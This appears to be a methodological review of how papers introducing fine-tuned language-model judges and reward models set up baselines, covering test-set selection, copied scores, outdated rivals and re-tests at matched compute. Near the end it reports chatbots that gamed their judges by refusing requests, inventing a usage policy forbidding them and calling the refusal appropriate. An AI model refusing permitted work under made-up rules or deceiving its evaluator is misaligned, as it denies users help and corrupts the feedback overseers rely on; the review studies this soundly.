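How much unequal tuning matters in a published comparison depends on how the researchers chose their own judge's settings and what they gave the baselines. Five papers that each introduce a fine-tuned language model as a judge show how much of this a reader can find out: *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They can illustrate these practices, but five papers are too few to show how common any of them is in the field.

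| Proposed judge | Data behind its settings | Baseline scores marked as copied | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | RewardBench accuracy, and a development set for one training setting | 8 of 13 on RewardBench | Mostly models from 2024 and 2025 |
| JudgeLRM | None named; variants compared on a test set | 6 of 8 earlier judges | Judges from 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 |
| CompassJudger-2 | The four test benchmarks | None | Models from 2024 and 2025 |
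| FairJudge | Variants compared on the three test sets | None | Two judges from 2023 and a newer one, plus general models |
| RIGHTDIFF | Variants compared on the two test benchmarks | None | Prompted models from 2024, and newer fine-tuned judges |

### How the developers chose their own settings

Whitehouse and colleagues write that "Model selection is based on overall accuracy on RewardBench", and they also report J1's RewardBench score as a result. This selection on the test set probably inflated the score only slightly. They don't say how many checkpoints they compared, but if there were twenty equally good checkpoints whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, picking the highest-scoring one would add about 0.6 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's score.

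The smaller J1 model scores 85.7 on RewardBench, 2.7 points above EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 preference pairs by an overlapping team. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scores 93.3, half a point below EvalPlanner, despite selection on RewardBench. J1 beats EvalPlanner at both sizes on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the paper's other benchmarks, for which RewardBench served as a validation set.

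Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 with four versions of the loss function and compared them on the same four benchmarks they use for their main results. The versions averaged 69.5, 69.9, 70.0 and 72.1, and they adopted the highest-scoring one. The best rival judge of that size averages 62.3, so all four versions beat it by more than 7 points.

The larger CompassJudger-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, has a narrower lead. It averages 73.3, only 1.4 points above the general model Qwen3-235B. The winning loss function had added 2.2 points to the smaller model, mostly from one benchmark, RMB. If part of that gain was specific to these benchmarks, the larger model's lead could be too.

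The other papers contain ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues tested two alternative reward rules for their 7-billion-parameter judge on PandaLM's human-labelled test set. The published version has an F1 of 75.1, compared with 70.4 and 71.3 for the alternatives and 72.5 for DeepSeek-R1. The claim to have beaten R1 therefore depends on which reward rule they used. If they picked the rule after seeing these scores, some of the 2.6-point lead may be luck. Fixing it beforehand would have avoided this selection problem, but the published results don't show when they chose it.

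RIGHTDIFF raises the same question. It averages 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.6 for GPT-4o, the best prompted judge in the comparison. The four alternative reward designs that Chen and colleagues tried average between 78.6 and 80.5 on the same two benchmarks. Two of them beat GPT-4o by less than a point, one ties with it and one scores lower.

### What the baselines received

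Each of the five papers includes its judge's base model or an earlier training stage as a baseline somewhere. This is usually the most informative baseline, but the gain over it can depend on how the base model had to answer.

The clearest example is J1, whose 8-billion-parameter judge scores 42.0% on JudgeBench in the main results, compared with 32.3% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both models compare the two responses directly. In a later experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues had models rate each response separately.

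| Judge on JudgeBench | Compares the pair | Rates each response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 46.3% |
| J1, 8 billion parameters | 42.0% | 57.7% |
| Gain | 9.7 | 11.4 |

Llama without J1's training gains 14 points when it gives ratings instead of comparisons, enough to overtake the J1 model in the main results. J1's training still adds about 10 points in either format (the second J1 score belongs to a version trained to give ratings). A paper that reported only J1's score with ratings and Llama's score with comparisons would have shown a gain of 25 points.

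This makes one of CompassJudger-2's largest gains hard to interpret. Its base model, Qwen2.5 7B, scores 23.2% on JudgeBench, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing when a judge must be right in both orders. CompassJudger-2 scores 63.1%. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 14.8 points over the base model on four benchmarks, and JudgeBench alone contributes 10 of those. A model that scores this low may be contradicting itself or giving answers that the scoring program can't read. A different format might have fixed some of these failures without any training, as it did for Llama.

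The choice of base model matters in a similar way for FairJudge. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images, which appears in their ablations but not in their main results. On PandaLM's test set, Qwen3-VL-8B has an F1 of 54.1, averaged over the verdicts "A", "B" and "tie", and FairJudge has 72.2. Qwen3-8B, which is in the main results, has 63.8. Training therefore seems to add 18 points to the base model's F1, but FairJudge scores only 8 points higher than Qwen3-8B, an off-the-shelf model of the same size. In plain agreement with the human labels, FairJudge leads both models by about 7 points.

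A good part of JudgeLRM's gain comes from pairs that humans called ties. Its 7-billion-parameter version leads its base model by 15.2 points of F1 on the PandaLM data. Chen and colleagues also report results without the ties, and there the lead falls to 9.0 points, while the lead over DeepSeek-R1 falls from 2.6 points to 0.1. They also include a well-matched baseline, the same base model fine-tuned on the same training set by ordinary supervised learning, which gives much better evidence for reinforcement learning than the comparison with the untrained model. JudgeLRM beats this baseline by 7.1 points on PandaLM's test set and by 1.7 on JudgeLM's, where GPT-4 supplied the labels.

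### Copied scores

In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues put a dagger beside every baseline score they took from another paper or a leaderboard. One of these is the RewardBench score of 69.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, J1's base model, so even the comparison with the base model uses a copied score. *CompassJudger-2* reports 73.6 for the same model on the same benchmark. J1's gain over its base model is 16 points with the first score and 12 with the second.

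Differences of this size also turn up elsewhere:

| Baseline and test | First figure | Second figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 69.5 (*J1*, copied) | 73.6 (*CompassJudger-2*) | 4.1 |
| JudgeLM-7B, agreement on JudgeLM's test set | 81.1 (*JudgeLRM*) | 78.0 (*FairJudge*) | 3.1 |
| PandaLM-7B, agreement on PandaLM's test set | 59.3 (*JudgeLRM*) | 65.8 (*FairJudge*) | 6.6 |
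| PandaLM-7B, F1 on PandaLM's test set | 54.6 (*JudgeLRM*) | 46.2 (*FairJudge*) | 8.3 |
| Con-J-7B, RMB | 71.5 (*CompassJudger-2*, main results) | 79.5 (*CompassJudger-2*, appendix) | 8.0 |

PandaLM-7B does better in *FairJudge* by one measure and worse by the other, so neither paper reports consistently worse results for it. The two figures for Con-J on RMB come from a single paper. The first is below CompassJudger-2's score of 73.9, and the second is above it. If the second is right, CompassJudger-2 loses that benchmark and its average lead over Con-J shrinks from 9.9 points to 7.9.

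Readers can sometimes detect copied scores that a paper doesn't label as copied. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen and colleagues don't say whether they ran the prompted judges themselves. Their RewardBench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly match the copied ones in *J1* in all four sections. GPT-4o's scores match too, except that the safety and reasoning figures are swapped, which doesn't affect the average. Both papers probably took the numbers from the same source, with two columns mixed up in one of the papers.

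Zhang and colleagues must have run the baselines on JudgerBenchV2, because their paper introduces that benchmark. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs in its main set and 620 in total, the new judge and its predecessor, CompassJudger-1, seem to have been tested on different sets of questions. Twelve of the fourteen JudgeBench scores in the main results correspond to a whole number of correct pairs out of 620. The other two, 46.00% and 62.29%, belong to the two versions of CompassJudger-1 and correspond only to 161 and 218 correct pairs out of 350. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, JudgeBench accounts for 0.8 of the new judge's 1.7-point average lead.

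The most prominent claim based on a copied score is that JudgeLRM's 3-billion-parameter version "surpasses GPT-4". Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 72.1 for their judge on the PandaLM data and 61.8 for GPT-4, a score they mark as coming from an earlier paper. The gap is too large to dismiss as a difference in setup, but the GPT-4 score is an old result for a prompted model, and prompted models can do much better on this test with some tuning. The best of Salinas and colleagues' tuned judges matches JudgeLRM's 78% agreement with the human labels without any training, though it uses a larger model.

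### The age of the rivals

*RIGHTDIFF* describes its judge as better than leading proprietary ones. The prompted judges in the comparison are Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024 and GPT-4o from August 2024, all roughly two years old when the paper appeared. Chen and colleagues used several newer models for other purposes. For example, they used Qwen3.5-397B to annotate their training data, but they don't report how well it judges the benchmark pairs.

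Figures published in 2025 already contradicted the broader claim. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.1 on RewardBench and 80.8 on RM-Bench, an average of 84.0. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 averages 89.6. RIGHTDIFF averages 81.1. Comparing scores across papers has the weakness just described, but the 8.5-point gap between RIGHTDIFF and R1 is larger than any discrepancy in the table above.

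This doesn't undermine RIGHTDIFF's results against judges of its own size. J1's 8-billion-parameter version averages about 79.6, 1.5 points below RIGHTDIFF. Five of the seven fine-tuned generative judges in the comparison use Qwen3-8B, as RIGHTDIFF does, and the best of those averages 78.3. Chen and colleagues therefore have decent evidence that their judge beats others built on the same model, though the training data differ.

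FairJudge shows that beating an old judge can mean little. On RewardBench, it agrees with the labels on 84.8% of pairs, more than 30 points ahead of PandaLM (53.0%) and JudgeLM (46.6%), two judges from 2023 that score close to chance. Yang and colleagues also tested FairJudge's base model, which reaches 82.1% without any training as a judge, so the relevant gain is 2.7 points.

More recent judges would have been harder to beat. On RewardBench, the 2025 papers report 85.7 for J1 (8 billion parameters) and 91.0 for CompassJudger-2 (7 billion). On PandaLM's test set, FairJudge agrees with 76.8% of the human labels, while Chen and colleagues reported 78.3% for JudgeLRM a year earlier. This gap of 1.5 points doesn't show that JudgeLRM is better, since the two papers' scores for PandaLM-7B differ by more than that. But it does mean that FairJudge's lead over the judges in its own table can't establish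 that it was the best available.

Comparisons with recent baselines can also be unfair, sometimes in the baselines' favour. The CompassJudger-2 paper compares its models with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, both current when it appeared. These baselines are also two of the three models whose majority vote determines the correct answers on JudgerBenchV2. DeepSeek-V3 scores 64.4 on that benchmark, higher than either version of CompassJudger-2.

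### Papers that tuned their baselines

Some papers give prompted judges more than a default prompt. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can tell which of two short stories received more upvotes on the website Reddit. Its developers trained their own reward models on 43,827 such pairs, and they wanted the prompted judges to have a good chance too. They proceeded as follows:

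1. They wrote six prompts with different criteria. Three of these told the judge to predict Reddit votes.
2. They took 500 validation pairs from the training data and tested each prompt on a mid-sized model from each family, such as Llama.
3. They used the winning prompt for every model in that family.
4. They ran each judge in both orders on 2,480 separate test pairs and averaged the results.

They also tried automatic prompt optimisers, which produced worse prompts. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and the best trained reward models reached 78%. The prompt search used separate data, so it didn't inflate the baselines' scores. It also makes a poor prompt a less likely explanation for the 5-point gap than it would be with a default prompt.

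The search may still have missed an important setting, because all six prompts require the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing a story. When Fein and colleagues trained their own generative judges to do this, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The effect on Claude might be different, since those judges were trained on explanations written by another model. But Salinas and colleagues also found that explanations reduced agreement with human votes, so a verdict-only prompt would have been worth testing.

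Malik and colleagues reported the better of two prompting methods for each general language model on RewardBench 2. Their own reward models appear in the same ranking, so this was technically test-set selection in the baselines' favor. With two tries on 1,865 prompts, luck would add only 0.3 to 0.6 points. That small bias is worth accepting to avoid a format that suits a model badly, given that Llama 3.1 8B gained 14 points on JudgeBench from a change of format.

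When authors can't use equal settings, they can measure how much the difference matters. Verma and colleagues did this for a temperature mismatch in AgentJudgeBench, and the effect was small enough to ignore.

### Reasons for the gaps, and the limits of disclosure

Researchers have ordinary reasons for copying published scores and keeping old baselines. Tuning large models and running them over several benchmarks costs money, although Salinas and colleagues' costs suggest that a prompt search for one open model is affordable. Companies change and withdraw closed models, so a published score may be the only one available. Using the same figures as earlier papers also lets readers follow progress across papers. A copied score can even be more favorable to a baseline than a rerun, because the baseline's developers knew how to get the best results from it. Other researchers may not, as when Lin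 and colleagues tried to adapt DIR and failed.

Old judges can also be sensible baselines. PandaLM and JudgeLM each come with a test set that later papers use, and FairJudge's training data derives from JudgeLM-style records, so omitting these two judges would look odd. Relying mainly on old judges for comparison is a problem, but adding one or two recent ones would solve it.

Disclosure helps most with copied scores. *J1* marks them with daggers, so a reader can set those rows aside and look at EvalPlanner, which had the same training data. The daggers don't show how far the copied scores would move in a rerun, and the discrepancies between papers suggest they could move several points in either direction.

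Readers can learn much less about tuning effort from what papers disclose. Whitehouse and colleagues state that they selected on RewardBench, and Zhang and colleagues state that they chose their loss function based on benchmark results. Developers who don't report how they made such choices may also have selected on the test set, or may have used a proper validation set. Marking down only the papers that report test-set selection would therefore penalise openness. Even a full account of the final settings omits the prompts and checkpoints that the developers tried and dropped. Nobody can say how much of a proposed judge's lead would remain if the baselines had received a similar search.

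## Published claims re-tested against stronger or matched baselines

Several teams have re-tested the published advantages of various kinds of judge, using new data, stronger baselines or equal budgets. The advantage often shrank, but in several cases the new method still outperformed the baseline.

### Fine-tuned judges on one another's tests

JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus are fine-tuned judges from 2023. Their developers reported results comparable to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on test sets they had built the same way as their training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested the released models on one another's test sets. The first three columns show agreement with the labels, and the last shows correlation with reference ratings.

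| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

On these measures, all four judges beat GPT-3.5 on their own tests, but only Prometheus beats GPT-4. Prometheus does much worse on the other three tests, which ask for the better of two responses, because its developers trained it to rate one response at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it compare the two responses directly, it scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test. The 54.2% in the table comes from having it rate each response separately and then comparing the ratings. The format therefore accounted for about half of its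 60-point deficit to GPT-4 in direct comparison.

Judges that can compare pairs transferred better. On PandaLM's human-labeled test, Auto-J scores 3 points above PandaLM itself, and JudgeLM scores less than a point below PandaLM. PandaLM's 69.0% is also higher than the scores *JudgeLRM* and *FairJudge* report for it on the same test.

The fine-tuned judges trailed GPT-4 by more on new tasks. LLMBar pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and in four of its five parts the incorrect answer looks more polished. The fine-tuned judges average 25% to 31% on those four parts, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 averages 73%. On a factuality test with question-and-answer items, Auto-J scores 58.3% and Prometheus 47.9%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues searched for the best decision threshold for Auto-J and Prometheus, so a poor threshold can't explain this gap.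 Salinas and colleagues found a similar weakness in PandaLM, which did worse on Chatbot Arena prompts than a rule that always picks the longer response.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained three models on each judge's data: a Vicuna model that writes its verdict, a Vicuna model with a classification layer, and a DeBERTa classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, these scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The small classifier was also competitive on PandaLM's and Prometheus's tests, but it fell 16 points behind the first Vicuna model on Auto-J's, possibly because many of those items were too long for it. A high score on a judge's own test is therefore weak evidence that the judge has learned to evaluate in general. A small classifier trained on the same labels would be an informative baseline that needs little compute.

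These results are strong evidence against the claim that a fine-tuned judge can replace GPT-4 everywhere. They are weaker evidence against fine-tuning as a method, because GPT-4 is a much stronger model than the ones these judges started from. Testing the method would require running the original Vicuna and Llama models on the same new tasks. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, which probably raises GPT-4's score on it. An updated version by Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) adds DeepSeek-V3, which scores 76.0% on PandaLM's human-labelled test, matching GPT-4 without any training as a judge.

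### Newer response models and unseen questions

A judge can also lose accuracy when the responses come from better models, even if the format and task stay the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine chat models answer hard math problems with known answers. The four weaker models solved 17% to 26%, and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same model.

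The study fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) with three training methods: imitating correct judgements, contrasting correct judgements with incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and combining the two. This gave nine judges trained on the weaker models' responses and nine on the stronger models' responses.

| What changes | What stays the same | Change in accuracy, in points |
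|---|---|---|
| Test responses, from weaker to stronger | Judges trained on weaker responses | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| Training responses, from weaker to stronger | Tests on stronger responses | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Training responses, from weaker to stronger | Tests on weaker responses | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Test questions, from those used in training to new ones | The models that write the responses | +0.6 to −10.2 |

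The losses in the first row seem to come more from the mismatch between training and test responses than from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. Eight of the nine judges trained on stronger responses did better on stronger responses than on weaker ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary. When Singh and colleagues gave the three older DPO judges further training on the stronger responses, two of them came within a point of judges trained only on those responses, while the third was still 3.3 points behind.

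The last row matters most for comparisons with prompted judges. Both of its conditions use new responses, but 17 of the 18 judges did worse when the questions were also new. A proposed judge tested on questions from its own training data could therefore gain several points that a prompted baseline wouldn't. Removing only the training responses from a test set would not prevent this contamination.

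The two groups of response models differ in size and family as well as strength, and the stronger models aren't always newer. Qwen2.5 7B, in the stronger group, came out a month before Ministral 8B, in the weaker one. All of these comparisons are between fine-tuned judges, so they don't show how much accuracy a prompted judge would lose on stronger responses.

### Corrected labels and worked examples for fact-checkers

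In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-tested a 7-billion-parameter version of the fact-checker MiniCheck against larger general models. On 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, MiniCheck ranked second of nine models, with an F1 of 73.4 averaged over the two labels. They then corrected 117 wrong labels and removed 159 ambiguous examples. Every model's score rose, but MiniCheck fell to fifth with 81.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first with 86.0.

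The search for bad labels probably favoured the general models. It covered only examples on which at least one of four general models disagreed with the label, so it would have missed wrong labels that all four accepted. Leaving those four models out of the ranking reduces this bias, but other general models are likely to make similar judgements. However, people confirmed every correction, so the original ranking was also partly wrong.

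Seo and colleagues built a simple, stronger baseline by adding nine worked examples to the prompt. This improved 11 of 12 general models and put OpenAI's o1 first overall. They note that earlier papers often left this baseline out. MiniCheck still performs reasonably well for a small model, since it ties with Qwen2.5 32B and beats Llama 3.3 70B when those models get no examples.

### Generative reward models and majority voting at equal compute

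One way to get a better answer from a language model is majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. It needs no reward model. Another way is to have a generative reward model write a check of each solution, often several times, and keep the solution with the best average verdict. Earlier papers compared the two methods at the same number of solutions. On that basis, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that checks each solution 32 times needs only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

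That comparison leaves out the cost of writing the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, include it as follows, using the same size of model to solve and to check:

1. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token (roughly, a word or part of one) that it writes.
2. If a solution has $T$ tokens, writing $S$ solutions costs $2PTS$.
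3. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, checking every solution $V$ times costs another $2P\lambda TSV$.
4. Dividing the total by $2PT$, the cost of one solution, gives

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Majority voting has $V = 0$, so 64 solutions use 64 units of compute. For the fine-tuned reward model, $\lambda$ is 2, so generating one solution and checking it 32 times uses 65 units. Sixteen solutions checked this way use 1,040 units, about 16 times as much as the 64 votes they replace.

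Using fewer checks per solution helps the reward model, but not enough to beat voting at small budgets. Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations of the number of solutions ($S$) and checks per solution ($V$), and found that the reward model needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the reward model outperformed it only at larger budgets. The same reversal appeared with other models and tasks. The table gives the reward model's compute as a multiple of voting's.

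| Reward model and task | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, GPQA (science questions) | Not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
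| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

So the claim that generative reward models are more efficient fails at small budgets, but they can reach higher accuracy at large ones, as claimed. The smaller gains are uncertain because the MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test only 64. A 2.5% gain on GPQA is less than two problems.

The compute estimates are also rough. Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the maximum lengths they allowed rather than the average number of tokens written. If the checks usually ended before the limit, the reward model used less compute than estimated. On the other hand, the estimates omit the compute used to train it, which involved explanations written by GPT-4o. Majority voting only works when answers can be matched, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't serve as a baseline for judging essays.

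### A scalar reward model that beats voting at almost no cost

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tried to keep the benefit of checking solutions while using less compute. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar reward model, which reads each solution once and generates no text. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem takes $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations, about 2% of the $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ needed to generate them. A single round of checks by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model, takes $3.1 \times 10^{16}$.

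Picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting on three of four benchmarks, because a few wrong solutions get very high scores. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the scores with the vote. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer. Their other method, pessimistic verification, takes the mean score $\bar{r}_a$ of the $n_a$ solutions that give answer $a$, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

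$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions, and $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, controls the size of the penalty.

| Method, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
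| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The lead over voting holds at matched compute, because the extra 2% is too little to generate a 33rd solution for the vote. It also doesn't depend on the choice of $\alpha$, because the weighted vote has no $\alpha$ and does almost as well. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 2.5-point lead there amounts to less than one problem. The paper's narrow confidence intervals, about half a point either way, come from resampling the solutions and don't account for uncertainty from the choice of problems. The small gains on all four benchmarks are better evidence than the AIME result alone.

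Whether the combined methods beat Heimdall also depends on the budget. They lead by 6.1% at $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations and by 2.5% at $10^{16}$, but Heimdall with two checks per solution overtakes them above $2.2 \times 10^{16}$, roughly the compute needed for 35 solutions. The paper's headline 15.3% advantage applies to a time limit of 13.8 minutes and falls to 2.8% at 15.7 minutes. The two reward models also differ in size and training data, so even at equal compute or time, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring solutions instead of writing out checks.

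### Process and outcome reward models

A process reward model learns from a label for each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model learns from a single label for the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of labels on otherwise identical training data. A larger process reward model supplied the step labels and one set of outcome labels, and a second set of outcome labels came from checking the final answer. Step labels gave better results at every amount of training data tested when the models chose among 500 solutions.

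The choice of baseline mattered here too. Models trained on the larger model's outcome labels did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks, which accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Using only the weaker baseline would have exaggerated the benefit of step labels. The paper reports both baselines and leaves the choice to readers.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a process reward model consistently beat an outcome reward model on mathematics problems but not on science questions or programming. The process model's step labels covered only mathematics, so the result may reflect missing data more than a general weakness of step labels.

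*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) built four kinds of reward model on the same 14-billion-parameter base model and tested them on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. The table shows accuracy with 16 responses per question. The scalar process model scores each response by its lowest step score.

| Method | Responses from Gemma 2 9B | Responses from Llama 3.1 70B |
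|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Scalar, outcome | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Scalar, process | 64.9% | 61.3% |
| Generative, outcome | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Generative, process | 64.3% | 62.2% |

The process models have no advantage here, and the generative process model trails the generative outcome model by 5.6 and 2.4 points. With a shared base model, the generative outcome model still leads the scalar outcome model by 5.0 and 2.7 points. But this comparison fixes the number of responses, not the compute, so the scalar model might catch up if the compute used for the generative model's written checks went to more responses instead.

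### Fine-tuning, rubrics and weights with the same labels

Comparisons can also give each method the same number of labels. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge first compares two responses on 87 narrow attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. A logistic regression then learns from labelled pairs how much weight to give each attribute, while the language model stays unchanged. Cao and colleagues compared this reweighting with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and with a prompt containing a rubric. They tested four judges on 11,765 held-out pairs from 17 datasets.

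| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, all 35,156 labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
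| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting, the same six attributes | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beats fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. With all the labels, fine-tuning wins on the three Qwen judges by 1.4 to 3.4 points, so a test at only one label budget could have favored either method. The abstract's claim that reweighting outperforms fine-tuning holds only for the smaller budget or for Llama 4 Scout. Fine-tuning may have suited Llama badly, since it made that judge worse with 256 labels and improved it by only 1.6 points with all of them.

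The rubric comparison is more closely matched than it appears, but still uneven. Both methods use the six attributes with the largest weights in the training data. Reweighting also learns from the labels how much each attribute should count, while the rubric leaves the weighting to the judge. Even so, the two methods perform equally well on Qwen3.5 27B.

The methods still differ in how many model calls they need. Full reweighting takes 174 calls per pair because it asks about 87 attributes in both response orders. The six-attribute version takes 12, and a fine-tuned or rubric-prompted judge can take just one or two. Someone with few labels and few pairs to judge might accept 174 calls per pair, but that would be hard to justify when training a chatbot on millions of responses.

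### The cost of thinking judges

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave the non-thinking side of their comparison several kinds of help and counted the cost of each. They used small Qwen3 models that can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer without doing so. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the averages over the four sections of RewardBench are:

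| Help given to the judge | Gain over the plain prompt, in points | Compute relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs combined | 0.9 | 3.0× |
| Three worked examples | 3.1 | 3.7× |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| A rubric | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Thinking mode | 10.5 | 1.8× |

Thinking still clearly outperforms every alternative, including those that use more compute. Jayarao and colleagues emphasise the contrast with seven worked examples, which use the most compute. The rubric is more competitive, with almost half the gain of thinking for about a third of the extra compute, and it scores higher on safety items (95.3% compared with 87.7%). However, they wrote separate rubrics for each part of RewardBench, so some of that success may come from fitting the benchmark. Their main results also omit a thinking judge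 with a rubric, which would be an obvious choice for a user.

Thinking adds about 19 points each on the reasoning and trick-question sections, but only 3.5 on safety and 1 on ordinary chat. This helps explain why Yamauchi and colleagues, and Verma and colleagues, found little benefit from reasoning when the prompt already contained clear criteria or a rubric. The compute figures understate the delay for users, because a model can process many prompt tokens at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. The table also leaves out the compute used to run Claude for the reference answer.

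Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned both reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen3 judges to match the ratings of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning judges mostly agreed with the larger model more than the non-reasoning judges did, but afterwards the gap was much smaller. Anyone comparing a fine-tuned reasoning judge with a non-reasoning judge that had not been fine-tuned would have attributed much of the effect of training to reasoning.

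The difference reappeared in chatbots trained with the judges. Chatbots trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored higher with their own judge but lower with gpt-oss-120b. Even a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a chatbot that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, while a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion did not.

That lead is real by the study's own measure, but the chatbots achieved it by deception. They learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then describe the refusal as appropriate. The judges' training also wasn't fully matched. The reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its ratings, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the training, the reasoning judges lost their advantage in training chatbots, so the richer training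 data accounts for part of the lead.

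## What leaderboards and successor benchmarks show

A single paper rarely shows how many configurations its developers tried, but the scores of many models can show whether a field has tuned to a benchmark. If it has, high scores on that benchmark should predict scores on newer ones less well. RewardBench is suited to this check because its leaderboard had 166 models by 2025 and several newer benchmarks cover similar material.

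### RewardBench and its successor

Malik and colleagues tested their own reward models and outside ones on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They report that scores on the two benchmarks were less correlated for the outside models, and suggest "metric capture", meaning that developers may have fitted their models to the original RewardBench. The correlation was 0.97 for 17 of their own models, but they give no figure for the outside models.

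Three models that the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences raise that correlation from 0.90 to 0.97. They score between 22 and 68 on RewardBench, while the other 14 score between 76 and 89, and including a few very bad models raises a correlation.

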